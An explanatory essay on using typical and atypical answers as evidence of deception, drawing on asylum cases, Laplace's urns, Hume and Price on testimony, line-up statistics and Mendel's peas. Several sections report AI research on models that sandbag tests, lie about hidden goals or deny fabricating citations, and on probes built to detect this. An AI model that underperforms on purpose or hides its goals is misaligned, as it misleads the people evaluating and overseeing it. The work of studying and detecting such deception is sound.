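# Typical and atypical answers as evidence of deception in people and AI systems

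## What it means to judge an answer by its distance from a reference

Deception detection is the attempt to tell, from a speaker's answers or behaviour, whether the speaker is trying to mislead. In many of its methods, an examiner measures how far a new answer lies from a set of answers of a known kind, usually truthful ones, and treats that distance as evidence about the speaker's honesty. Judges and police officers do this informally, psychologists use lists of criteria, and AI researchers use statistics on the output and internal states of language models. Some examiners distrust unusual answers, some distrust very ordinary ones, and some distrust both.

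Xu Dong Chen, a Chinese citizen, faced both kinds of distrust in a New York immigration court. Chen said that he practised Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and that he feared returning. The immigration judge found that he had "clearly memorized his story" and was trying to repeat it by rote. The judge also found parts of the story implausible. For example, Chen knew that a villager had informed on him but not the villager's name or sex; he explained that he had heard the news only from his family. In *Xu Dong Chen v. Holder* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let both findings stand, along with findings that he had been inconsistent about some dates and travel. Another applicant, Yaowei Hou, lost in a different appeals court in 2019. In FindLaw's text of *Yaowei Hou v. Matthew G. Whitaker*, the immigration judge calls Hou's testimony "rehearsed or rote"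 and also faults him for attending a Spanish-language congregation without speaking Spanish.

Both men may have been lying, and the judges had other grounds. In criminal cases the truth sometimes comes out later. According to Pacific Standard's *Human Lie Detectors*, detectives thought Jeffrey Deskovic was too distraught about a classmate's murder and took this as a sign that he was lying about it. DNA tests freed him after 16 years in prison. Marty Tankleff drew suspicion because he showed too little grief, and a New York appeals court overturned his conviction in 2007. An innocent suspect who knew of both cases would have little idea how much grief to show. A truthful speaker is in a *double bind* when every answer they could give counts against them.

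So when does distance from a reference, in either direction, tell an examiner anything about deception?

### Lying, fabrication, error and sandbagging

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. The statement itself can be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies when he tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he believes the comrade is elsewhere, even though the comrade turns out to be there. Someone who sincerely but wrongly reports that the enemy has certain weapons is making an *honest error*, not lying.

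People can also deceive without lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes the American case of a Mr. Bronston, whose examiner asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but it hid the fact that he had held personal accounts.

AI researchers often drop the intention to deceive from their definitions because it is hard to establish in a machine. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, whether or not they are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) has a narrower target, strategic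 deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. That definition excludes mistakes and known falsehoods that have no deceptive purpose.

All of these definitions depend on what the speaker believes, which the sentence alone doesn't reveal. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector that scores well on such models may therefore be detecting something other than lies.

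*Fabrication* is broader than lying. It means presenting invented content as fact or memory, whether or not the speaker knows it is false. A language model that cites a non-existent journal article has fabricated, but it has lied only if it somehow registers that the article is invented. Cooney and colleagues built a model that does register this. It reasons explicitly about making up citations on AI safety, then denies the habit when asked.

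*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe it as a model concealing its true capabilities. A sandbagger must be able to do better, but it need not know the right answer to each question it gets wrong. A student, for example, can fail a multiple-choice exam by ticking the same box for every question. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, found nearly this behaviour in a small model, Llama-3-8B. When told to underperform on ten-option questions, it chose option E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which option was correct. To score reliably *worse* than a guesser on purpose, however, a test-taker has to recognise right answers and avoid them.

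A liar must believe the statement is false, though that belief may be mistaken, and someone making an honest error must believe it is true. A fabricator may believe either, and a sandbagger must be able to give a better answer.

### The parts of a distance-based detector

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same kind of device under the name out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the ones a system was built on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of such a detector, which apply directly here. A detector needs a reference set of answers, a way to turn each answer into something measurable, a score for how far a new answer lies from the set, and a threshold above which it flags the answer. The *reference distribution* is the spread of answers in the reference set. *Typicality*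 is closeness to what that distribution usually produces, and *atypicality*, or novelty, is distance from it.

The simplest score counts standard deviations from a mean. Suppose that truthful witnesses describe a burglary in 120 words on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A witness who uses 45 words scores

z = (45 − 120) / 30 = −2.5,

and one who uses 195 words scores +2.5. A detector that ignores the sign treats the two alike. For answers described by many numbers at once, the Mahalanobis distance does the same job while allowing for how the numbers vary together.

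The other common score is *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability under the reference distribution:

surprise = −log₂ p.

An answer that half of the reference speakers give carries 1 bit of surprise, and one that a single speaker in a thousand gives carries about 10. A language model assigns a probability to each word, and the surprises add up, so forty words at 3 bits each total 120 bits. Long answers therefore look improbable unless the detector divides by length. A high total does not by itself discredit a speaker. Laplace illustrated this with numbered tickets drawn from an urn, where any particular number is unlikely but one of them must be drawn.

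The threshold determines the *false positive rate*, the share of truthful answers that the detector flags. If the word counts follow a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations in either direction flags about 5% of truthful witnesses. This rate can be calculated from the reference alone, but the share of liars caught depends on how liars talk, and the reference has no data on that.

A *two-sided detector* flags answers that are too far from the reference and answers that are too close to it. The word-count detector flags both long and short answers, but it is not two-sided in this sense, because a witness who uses exactly 120 words scores zero and passes. To catch a suspiciously average answer, the examiner has to add a second threshold near zero.

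Judging different features of the same account can lead to opposite verdicts. *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases* (Baade and Gölz, 2023) examined 236 decisions by German courts. These courts start from the premise that people who lived through an event tell it differently from people who invent it, because inventors have to build at least partly from general knowledge. One widely used list of criteria in this tradition counts unusual details in favour of an account. But the plausibility of the events also matters. A British tribunal held against an applicant the "sheer improbability" of a prisoner wriggling free of one guard, dodging five more and vaulting a two-metre wall. The line between an unusual detail and an implausible event is not obvious, and an applicant has no way of knowing where a given judge will draw it.

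### Typical compared with what?

The German courts compare an answer with a general picture of truthful speakers that psychologists and judges have built up. A narrower reference is other people's answers to the same question. For example, an official who has heard ten applicants describe the same police station can ask how far an eleventh description differs from those ten. An examiner can also use the same speaker's other answers, given when the speaker had no reason to lie. For AI systems, the reference can also be a second model believed to be honest. Taylor and colleagues let a team of evaluators compare suspect models with a weaker model that the team knew to be benign. Some harmless models in the exercise had odd habits, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives, and in the first phase the evaluators wrongly accused all three harmless models.

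These references can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a man eats cold herring for breakfast nine days out of ten, in a town where one resident in a thousand does. If he says he ate herring this morning, the surprise is about 10 bits measured against his neighbours' answers and about 0.15 bits measured against his own past answers. If he says toast, which a third of the town eats and he eats one day in a hundred, the figures are 1.6 and 6.6 bits. An examiner will therefore doubt "herring" when comparing him with his neighbours, but "toast" when comparing him with his own past answers.

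In Cacioli's results, Llama-3-8B scored 26.4% on 500 ten-option law questions when answering normally and 15.6% when told to underperform. Guessing would give 10%, so a test that flags only scores below the guessing rate would miss the 15.6% result. That result is, however, more than five standard deviations below the model's own honest score.

### Detectors with and without a model of the deceiver

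A *one-class detector* is built from reference answers only. This is practical because truthful answers are easy to collect, while provably deceptive ones are scarce. But the detector cannot distinguish differences that suggest deception from those that don't. It gives weight to any departure from the reference, including an accent, nervousness or frequent double negatives.

Li and colleagues measured this drawback with images. They used the *AUC*, which for a lie detector is the chance that it scores a random deceptive answer above a random truthful one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and a lower figure means that the truthful answer usually gets the higher score, as it does 70% of the time when the AUC is 0.3. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance score to detect dogs as foreign. The AUC was 0.537. The network had learned nothing that separates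 dogs from cats, so dogs received typical scores.

With larger models, keeping only the measurements that best separated a given foreign collection from the reference raised the AUC by over ten percentage points on average. But measurements chosen for one foreign collection did worse on others. The best way to measure distance therefore depends on what the detector is meant to catch, and a one-class detector is built without examples of it.

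The alternative is to model deceivers as well. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked language models a fixed set of unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie and trained a simple classifier on the replies. Such a classifier compares the replies with those that follow lies and those that follow honest answers, so strangeness common to both doesn't count as evidence of lying. Its weakness is that it is fitted only to the liars in its training data. When Cooney and colleagues moved from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy of detectors that use internal activations or output probabilities fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.50.

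### From distance to evidence

The witness in the earlier example gave an answer 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. If truthful answers follow a bell curve, about 1.2% of truthful witnesses give answers at least that far out. If 12% of liars do, the answer is ten times as probable from a liar and counts against the witness. If 1.2% of liars do, it has no bearing on honesty. If liars play safe and stay near the middle, so that only 0.12% of them give such answers, it is good evidence that the witness is truthful. The distance is the same in all three cases. It measures how well the answer fits the reference, and using it as evidence of deception requires comparing how often liars and truthful witnesses give answers that far out.

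The *likelihood ratio* makes that comparison by dividing the probability of the answer if the speaker is deceiving by its probability if the speaker is truthful. In the three cases above, it is 10, 1 and 0.1. A ratio above 1 points towards deception, a ratio below 1 points towards honesty, and a ratio of 1 gives no evidence either way.

Berger trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. On a small Llama model, a probe given bare statements flagged 83.5% of lies and 22.7% of honest answers, so a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.835 / 0.227, or about 3.7. A second probe, given each statement as the reply to a question, flagged the same share of lies but only 7.2% of honest answers. A flag from this probe has a likelihood ratio of 11.6, about three times as high.

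What an examiner should then believe depends also on where they started. The *prior* is the probability of deception before the answer comes in, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. A natural source for the prior is the *base rate*, the share of deceptive answers among all the answers examined. If 20 answers in every 100 are deceptive, the base rate is 20% and the prior odds are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

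posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A flag from Berger's first probe raises the probability of deception from 20% to about 48%, and a flag from the second raises it to about 74%.

Sometimes the words of an answer give no evidence of whether it is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though one of them has it and is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form and content, so any score computed from the text puts both denials at the same distance from any reference, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A probe on the models' activations flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of about 31. The researchers could calculate that ratio because they knew which model had the goal.

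## When an improbable answer is evidence of lying

People often reject a story because the event it describes is unlikely. To get a likelihood ratio, they also have to ask how likely a liar would have been to tell that particular story. The French mathematician Laplace used a pair of urns to separate these two probabilities in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his treatise on probability.

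### Laplace's two urns

An urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets. A witness watches someone draw one and reports that it was number 79. The witness never misreads a ticket and tells the truth nine times in ten.

Imagine 10,000 such draws. Ticket 79 comes out about 10 times, and the witness truthfully reports it 9 times. Some other ticket comes out 9,990 times, and the witness lies about 999 of those draws. Each lie can name any of the 999 tickets still in the urn, so if the witness has no favourite, only one of the 999 lies names 79. That makes ten reports of "79", nine of them true:

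P(79 drawn, given the report) = (1/1000 × 9/10) / (1/1000 × 9/10 + 999/1000 × 1/10 × 1/999) = 9/10.

The report is exactly as credible as the witness was beforehand.

The other urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports a white ball. The white ball also comes out about 10 times in 10,000, and the witness truthfully reports it 9 times. A black ball comes out 9,990 times, and the witness again lies about 999 of them. But anyone lying about a black ball has to say "white", because there is no other colour to name. That makes 1,008 reports of "white", nine of them true:

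P(white drawn, given the report) = (1/1000 × 9/10) / (1/1000 × 9/10 + 999/1000 × 1/10) = 9/1008,

or a little under 1%.

Drawing "79" and drawing "white" each have a probability of one in a thousand. Both reports therefore carry about 10 bits of surprise, and a one-class detector built from truthful reports would score them the same. They differ in how many false reports a liar could have chosen from. The witness says "79" in one draw out of 1,000 whether lying or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The witness says "white" in 999 draws out of 1,000 when lying but in only one when truthful, so the ratio is 999.

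The result for ticket 79 depends on a liar being equally likely to name any of the wrong tickets, but Laplace warned that a witness may have a motive to name a particular one. If the witness has a bet on 79 and names it in one lie out of nine, there are 111 false reports of "79" for every 9 true ones, and the probability that the report is true drops from 90% to 7.5%.

Laplace's general formulas also allow for honest mistakes. If the witness lies once in ten times and, independently, misperceives the colour once in ten times, a report of "white" is true less than half a percent of the time. A false report is about equally likely to be a mistake or a lie, so the probability that the witness is trying to deceive rises from 10% to about 50%. For a witness with perfect eyesight, it would rise to 99%. An examiner may therefore have good reason to think a statement is false without having much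 reason to think the speaker lied.

### Hume's weighing and Price's lottery

Laplace's urn examples are part of a debate that began with miracles. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume argued that a person who hears of a miracle should compare how improbable it is that the event happened with how improbable it is that the witness is lying or mistaken, and "always reject the greater miracle". He applied the same reasoning to events that are merely unusual, where testimony loses force "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual". He even thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost had "reasoned justly".

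Richard Price, a friend of Thomas Bayes, after whom Bayes' rule is named, objected that this would rule out believing ordinary news. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price meant from the beginning to use Bayes's mathematics against Hume. Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) reprints Price's reply. Price wrote that the odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet everyone believes an ordinary report of it. He also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and mostly prints uncommon facts. A reader who rejected every story less probable than a newspaper error would reject two true stories for every false one.

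In a modern example from Millican's *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, a clerk records the winning number of a large lottery and gets it wrong 1% of the time, at random. A ticket holder who sees their own number in the newspaper can be 99% confident of having won. But on a natural reading of Hume's rule, they should disbelieve the newspaper, because a 1% chance of error is much larger than the chance of that ticket winning. The rule fails here because it counts every possible error against the report, when only an error that produced this exact number could have made the ticket holder wrongly believe they had won.

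Price overreached too, by claiming that a witness who is wrong one time in ten gives 9 to 1 odds to any event that the senses can judge, however improbable it was beforehand. He included the case of drawing the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. This is Laplace's second urn with the colours exchanged, and the probability that the witness's report is true is 1 in 12. Earman, who thinks very little of Hume's essay, concedes that Hume was right about the ball cases, where improbability does weaken testimony. But Earman argues that no story is too improbable to believe if the witness is reliable enough. However rare the white ball is, such a witness can make it more likely than not that someone drew it.

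Under Millican's correction to Hume's rule, testimony raises an improbable event's probability above one half only if a false report *of that event* would be even less probable than the event. Ticket 79 passes this test because a false report of it has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but the white ball fails because a false report of it has a probability of 1 in 10.

To apply the repaired rule, we need to know how often people falsely report that kind of thing, which is a question for psychology. Hume argues in the second part of his essay that people enjoy wonder, and that vanity and religious zeal lead them to invent marvels. Price accepted a version of this. He said he would believe a report that number 1500 came first out of a lottery, but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally probable. A person who makes up a result to impress an audience is more likely to pick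 number 1.

### Improbable in detail and improbable by type

Some of Hume's modern defenders treat an event's low probability as enough to discredit a witness who reports it. The philosopher Lydia McGrew argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (2025) that it matters why the event is improbable.

McGrew starts with a fair 100-ticket lottery and a witness who tells the truth 75% of the time. When the witness says that ticket 1 won, the probability that it did rises from 1% to 75%, and the witness's credibility stays at 75%. A second witness, equally reliable and unaware of the first report, then says that ticket 2 won. Because a truthful person would by now most probably have said "ticket 1", the second witness's credibility falls from 75% to about 43%. The probability that ticket 2 won rises from 1 in 396 to the same 43%. So a report can make its speaker look less honest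 while making its content more likely.

McGrew distinguishes events that are improbable only because someone describes them in detail from events that are improbable "by type". Any sufficiently detailed story is improbable. Meeting a neighbour called June who is walking a collie called Daisy is improbable, but so is every other equally specific encounter on a walk. Meeting June with an *elephant* called Daisy is improbable by type, because it is much less likely than the alternatives. McGrew counts an outcome as improbable by type if its probability is below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible outcomes.

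This depends on how one divides up the outcomes, and a reviewer pressed McGrew on that. Suppose that tickets 1 to 98 are blue and tickets 99 and 100 are red. McGrew says that a witness who reports ticket 99 does not lose credibility because red winners are rare, as long as colour has no influence on what the witness says, because ticket 99 is as likely as any other. But the same honest witness, reporting the same draw, would look much less credible if the examiner had asked only for the colour and the witness had said "red". This is now the problem of the black and white balls, and a witness who is truthful 75% of the time would be right only about 6% of the time when reporting red.

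Motive can matter more than rarity. In another of McGrew's examples, every lottery ticket has the same 1% chance of winning, and a woman announces the result while her brother, who owns ticket 1, threatens her to make her name it. She has scruples and fears the law, so before she speaks there is a 75.1% chance that she will tell the truth. If she lies when another ticket has won, there is a 40% chance that she names her brother's. If she announces ticket 1, the probability that she is telling the truth drops to 7.9%, and the likelihood ratio for deception is about 35. If she names another ticket, against her interest, the probability rises to about 83%, and the ratio is 0.6.

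McGrew acknowledges that the model doesn't allow the witness to stay silent and that, in most of the examples, liars are equally likely to tell any of a known number of false stories. Outside lotteries, nobody usually knows how many false stories a speaker could have told. McGrew also warns against using the argument to dismiss anyone who says something unwelcome, since even a report that damages its speaker can be a reason to take the reported event more seriously.

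A witness can also regain lost credibility. In one of McGrew's cases, a witness's credibility drops from 82.5% to about 56% for naming an unlikely ticket, then rises to 99.7% when an independent witness names the same one. It rises because two people who lie independently will rarely pick the same ticket out of 99. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Testimony* (2003), use the term "too-odd-not-to-be-true" for the reasoning that, when several independent witnesses agree, a less plausible report may deserve more confidence than a more plausible one.

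Philosophers dispute whether enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability. The computing pioneer Charles Babbage argued that they can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles*. Arif Ahmed replied in 2015 that real witnesses' reports are probably never independent in the way this argument requires, though he granted that much the same argument works if each further report keeps adding enough evidence. Laplace pointed out that witnesses' agreement is much weaker evidence if they could have talked to each other beforehand.

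### Henry's tall tales

In 2003 Robert Fogelin, one of the defenders McGrew answers, described an imaginary man called Henry. Henry tells his friends that he ran into Woody Allen in a bookshop. Then he says he once sat next to Desmond Tutu on a plane and was stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford. Each story is believable on its own, but after enough of them his friends stop believing any. Fogelin says this is because it is extremely improbable that all these things happened, and he thinks the same reasoning justifies rejecting a single report of a miracle.

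McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* (2012), assigns a 1% chance to each of Henry's encounters having happened and a 1% chance to Henry being an extravagant liar. If an encounter happened, or if Henry is such a liar, there is an 80% chance that he tells the story. Otherwise, he doesn't tell it.

| Stories told | Probability that Henry is a liar | Probability that the first encounter happened |
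|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| 2 | about 99% | about 2% |
| 3 | about 99.99% | just over 1% |

After one story, Henry's friends should be undecided about whether he is a liar. An honest Henry would tell it only if a 1% event had happened, so the likelihood ratio for lying is 100, just enough to offset the low starting probability that he is a liar. The next story multiplies the odds by 100 again, because lying explains every story, while honesty requires a separate coincidence for each. The second story also undoes the support that the first gave to the encounter it described, since lying now explains that story well enough.

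McGrew concludes that a single report, however improbable, can't have this structure. That is correct, but McGrew's own figures make the contrast less sharp than it sounds. If a liar were 80% likely to tell a particular story with a one-in-a-million chance of being true, that single story would also raise the probability that Henry is a liar to 99.99%. Usually a liar is much less likely to tell that particular story, because a liar who wants to tell an amazing story has many to choose from. McGrew's comparison with lotteries illustrates this. Someone has to win a million-ticket lottery, and a cheat might have rigged it for any of the ticket holders. When one person wins three separate 100-ticket lotteries, cheating for that person is a much better explanation, although the chance of winning all three fairly is also one in a million.

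The case against Henry also depends on the encounters being independent. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a job that involves meeting celebrities constantly, and that such people tell these stories as readily as liars do. Then "Henry has that job" and "Henry is a liar" start out equally probable and remain so however many stories he tells. People with unusual lives have many unusual things to report, and an examiner who treats each as a separate coincidence will badly overstate the evidence that they are lying.

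### The conditions, and a bizarre alibi

An improbable answer is evidence of lying only when liars have some reason or tendency to give it and truthful people rarely do. For example, truthful witnesses to a large lottery will rarely report that ticket 79 won, because it rarely wins. But that report isn't evidence of lying unless a liar would have some reason to name that ticket, such as a bet on it.

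The examiner should also decide what counts as odd before hearing the answer. Price gave the example of a man who says he passed through London's Guildhall during a lottery and heard his age, the day of the month and the year drawn together. Price would scarcely believe him. But if the man only reported the numbers, and his listeners noticed the coincidence themselves, Price would believe him as readily as if there were no coincidence. Almost any answer has something strange about it if one looks long enough. An examiner who checks 20 unrelated features, each of which looks odd in 5% of truthful answers, will find at least one oddity in 64% of truthful answers. An oddity noticed only afterwards can still suggest a hypothesis, but the examiner has to check in other cases whether liars produce it more often than truthful people do.

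Suppose the police ask a man where he was at nine on Tuesday evening, when someone burgled a house. He truthfully says he was chasing an escaped emu along a canal. This type of story is improbable, and perhaps one innocent man in 100,000 would tell it. But a burglar who can say anything he likes will probably say he was at home watching television. If only one burglar in a million would say he was chasing an emu, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the bizarre answer is evidence of *honesty*.

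The man's answer is harder to judge if his footprints are in the burgled garden. A guilty man now needs a story that explains them, and an animal chase is one of the few that would. Suppose one guilty man in 20 would use it. The police should compare this with how often innocent people who had run through the garden would give the same account. Few innocent people run through a stranger's garden at night, and chasing an animal is one of the likelier reasons for doing so. If one in 20 of those who do would give this account, the ratio is 1 and the emu story is not evidence either way. Using the figure of one innocent man in 100,000 would give a ratio of 5,000, but that figure doesn't take the footprints into account. The footprints may still be strong evidence against him, but the police should count them only once.

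Nobody has these rates for alibis involving emus, and an asylum judge who finds an escape implausible rarely has them for escapes. Psychologists can come closer to estimating them by asking people to rate the plausibility of accounts that the experimenters know to be true or false. In a single case, checking the strange part of the story is often more useful. If a farmer reported an emu missing that night, and the man had no way of hearing about it, his alibi is much stronger than "at home watching television" could have been, because a liar would have had to guess that an emu was missing.

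## When an answer is too ordinary or too uniform

If the man by the canal had said he was at home watching television, nobody would have called his alibi improbable, but some examiners would have distrusted it because it is what anybody would say. People also grow suspicious when ten witnesses all pick the same man out of a line-up, or when a scientist's results match the theory almost exactly. The phrase "too good to be true" covers all three cases, but the examiner makes a different comparison in each. The examiner compares the witnesses' answers with one another, the scatter in the scientist's data with the scatter that chance normally produces, and the alibi, which is a single answer, with what most people would say.

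### Unanimous witnesses

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true* that an examiner who allows for a small chance that the whole procedure has failed can become less confident as more witnesses identify the same suspect. Without that allowance, each additional identification should make the examiner more certain, provided the witnesses make mistakes independently.

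Gunn and colleagues give the example of a police line-up of six people. They took the error rates from an earlier experiment in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. 52% of witnesses picked the culprit when he was in the line-up, and 80% picked somebody when he was absent. Gunn and colleagues assume that those 80% chose at random among the six people, so 13.3% of all witnesses would pick the suspect if he were innocent. An identification is therefore about 3.9 times as probable if the suspect is guilty. If the odds start out even, three unanimous identifications raise the probability of guilt to 98%, and ten raise it above 99.99%.

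Now suppose that one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person in it who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. After *n* unanimous identifications,

P(guilty) = (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × (0.52ⁿ + 0.133ⁿ) + 2 × 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ).

Suppose there are 10,000 guilty suspects and 10,000 innocent ones, with 100 of each in biased line-ups. In sound line-ups, each witness has a 0.52 chance of picking a guilty suspect, so all ten witnesses will pick only about 14 of the 9,900 guilty suspects, and practically none of the innocent ones. In biased line-ups, all ten will pick about 35 of the guilty suspects and 35 of the innocent ones. About 49 of the 84 unanimous identifications are therefore correct, so the probability that a unanimously identified suspect is guilty is only 58.5%.

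| Unanimous identifications | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If one line-up in 100 is biased, confidence in the identification peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three.

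In a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the paper's conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated. He could not believe that the chance of the witnesses being right falls to that of a random guess. He suspected that the result depended on an assumption of independence, and he found no actual data on police line-ups in the paper.

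The criticism is fair for the two figures that drive the decline. Gunn and colleagues assumed the 1% failure rate and the 90% identification rate, although the 52% and 80% figures come from an experiment. They also assumed that a biased line-up is biased for every witness, but acknowledge that the police might run it properly for only some witnesses. The fall to 50% depends on a failed procedure giving no information. Gunn and colleagues discuss the alternative using a laboratory test that gives misleading results on contaminated pottery. If the test keeps a little of its accuracy on contaminated pots, confidence drops at first and then climbs back towards certainty as results accumulate.

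Unanimity lowers confidence when a failed procedure is more likely to produce it than a sound one. In the line-up, a sound procedure with a guilty suspect should yield about five identifications from ten witnesses, so ten would be unusual. If the witnesses were instead the suspect's neighbours, who recognise him 99% of the time and mistake someone else for him 1% of the time, a sound procedure with a guilty suspect would normally yield ten. With the same 1% of line-ups biased, the probability of guilt after ten identifications would be 99.6%.

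Suspicious agreement doesn't show that anyone lied. One of Gelman's readers pointed out that witnesses will make the same mistake if the suspect has one striking feature, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Another gave the example of a blond suspect, whom a hundred witnesses might pick because they all saw blond hair.

Agreement between independent witnesses can also be strong evidence of truth, as in the earlier lottery example. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies the same reasoning to two eyewitnesses who tell similar odd stories that would clear a defendant. An examiner comparing matching asylum statements, or matching accounts from two suspects, therefore needs to know whether the speakers had a common source.

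### Mendel's peas

Gunn and colleagues mention Gregor Mendel, the monk whose pea-breeding experiments founded genetics, as someone whose results came under suspicion for being too good. In one experiment Mendel expected three round peas for every wrinkled one. Among 7,324 peas, that means 5,493 round and 1,831 wrinkled. He reported 5,474 and 1,850. The *chi-square* statistic measures how far counts lie from a prediction:

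χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831 ≈ 0.26.

If the theory is right, honest counts of two categories have an average chi-square of 1 from chance alone. About 39% of them would come out at 0.26 or lower, so this experiment is not suspicious.

The statistician Ronald Fisher added up the chi-squares across Mendel's experiments in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936). Chance should have produced a total of about 84, but the total was 41.6. Fisher estimated the probability of such a close fit at about 7 in 100,000; a more exact calculation gives about 3 in 100,000. He concluded that someone had falsified most of the data to agree with Mendel's expectations. He thought an assistant who knew what Mendel hoped to find might have done it.

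Fisher also noticed that one set of results matched a prediction that was slightly wrong. Mendel expected a third of the plants showing a dominant trait to breed true, or 200 of 600. He counted a plant as breeding true if ten of its offspring all showed the trait. But each offspring of a plant that doesn't breed true has a 75% chance of showing the trait, so such a plant will pass this test by luck about 5.6% of the time. Mendel should have counted about 222 plants, but he reported 201. This is better evidence than the total, because honest results wouldn't tend to match a mistaken prediction. It isn't overwhelming, because the count is a little under two standard deviations from the correct prediction, and the gap shrinks if Mendel sowed more than ten seeds from each plant, as some of his defenders have suggested.

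Other people have explained the close fit without fraud. Some peas are hard to classify, and someone who expects a 3 to 1 ratio may sort the doubtful ones to match it without noticing. The biologist Franz Weiling argued in the 1960s that the results of pea crosses vary less than Fisher's calculation assumes. In 2010 the statisticians Ana Pires and João Branco proposed that Mendel repeated some of the experiments that fitted badly and reported the better result.

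If an experimenter runs every two-category count twice and keeps whichever result is closer to the theory, the average chi-square drops from 1 to about 0.36. Mendel's average was 0.50, which he could have reached by repeating only some of his experiments, without altering any numbers. Fisher's total is strong evidence against the combined claim that the counts were independent, were all reported, and varied as he assumed. It is much weaker evidence of deliberate fabrication, because several other habits would have produced an equally close fit.

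### The most probable answer and the typical set

The witness and pea examples both involve many observations. The idea that a single answer can be *too* probable comes from information theory, and a biased coin is the easiest way to see it.

Suppose that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads. Each head carries 0.15 bits of surprise and each tail carries 3.32, so all heads has the lowest possible surprise, 0.15 bits a flip. But the average surprise, which information theorists call the *entropy*, is

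H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits a flip.

A sequence with exactly ten tails has this average surprise. Each such sequence is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads, but there are about 17 trillion of them, so the coin produces one 13% of the time. It produces all heads about once in 38,000 attempts.

The *typical set* contains the sequences whose surprise per flip is close to the average:

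| −(1/n) log₂ p(sequence) − H | ≤ ε,

where *n* is the number of flips and ε is the amount of leeway. With a leeway of 0.2 bits, the typical set contains every sequence with between 4 and 16 tails. The coin lands in this set about 97% of the time. All heads falls outside it, 0.32 bits below the average, and so does a sequence with 30 tails.

If a man eats herring for breakfast nine days out of ten, as in the earlier example, a truthful 100-day diary will look like these coin flips, provided that one day's breakfast doesn't affect the next. "Herring" is the best guess for any given day, but a diary that lists only herring is suspicious because someone filling it in from habit might write that. If one in ten careless diarists would do so, the likelihood ratio favoring carelessness over truthfulness is nearly 4,000.

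The same reasoning does not apply to one short answer. If truthful speakers give an answer with probability *q*, its likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1/*q*, because liars can give it at most 100% of the time. Suppose 40% of innocent people would say they were at home watching television. Even if every burglar said the same, the ratio would be only 2.5. The all-herring diary can be strong evidence only because truthful people almost never produce it, although they produce every other *particular* diary even less often.

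The typical set is useful only when an answer has many parts whose surprises can average out, so it doesn't work for a single breakfast. "Herring" has 0.15 bits of surprise and "toast", if that is what he eats on the remaining days, has 3.32. Neither is within 0.2 bits of the 0.47 average, so an examiner who applied the formula to one morning would flag either answer.

### A typicality test for image models

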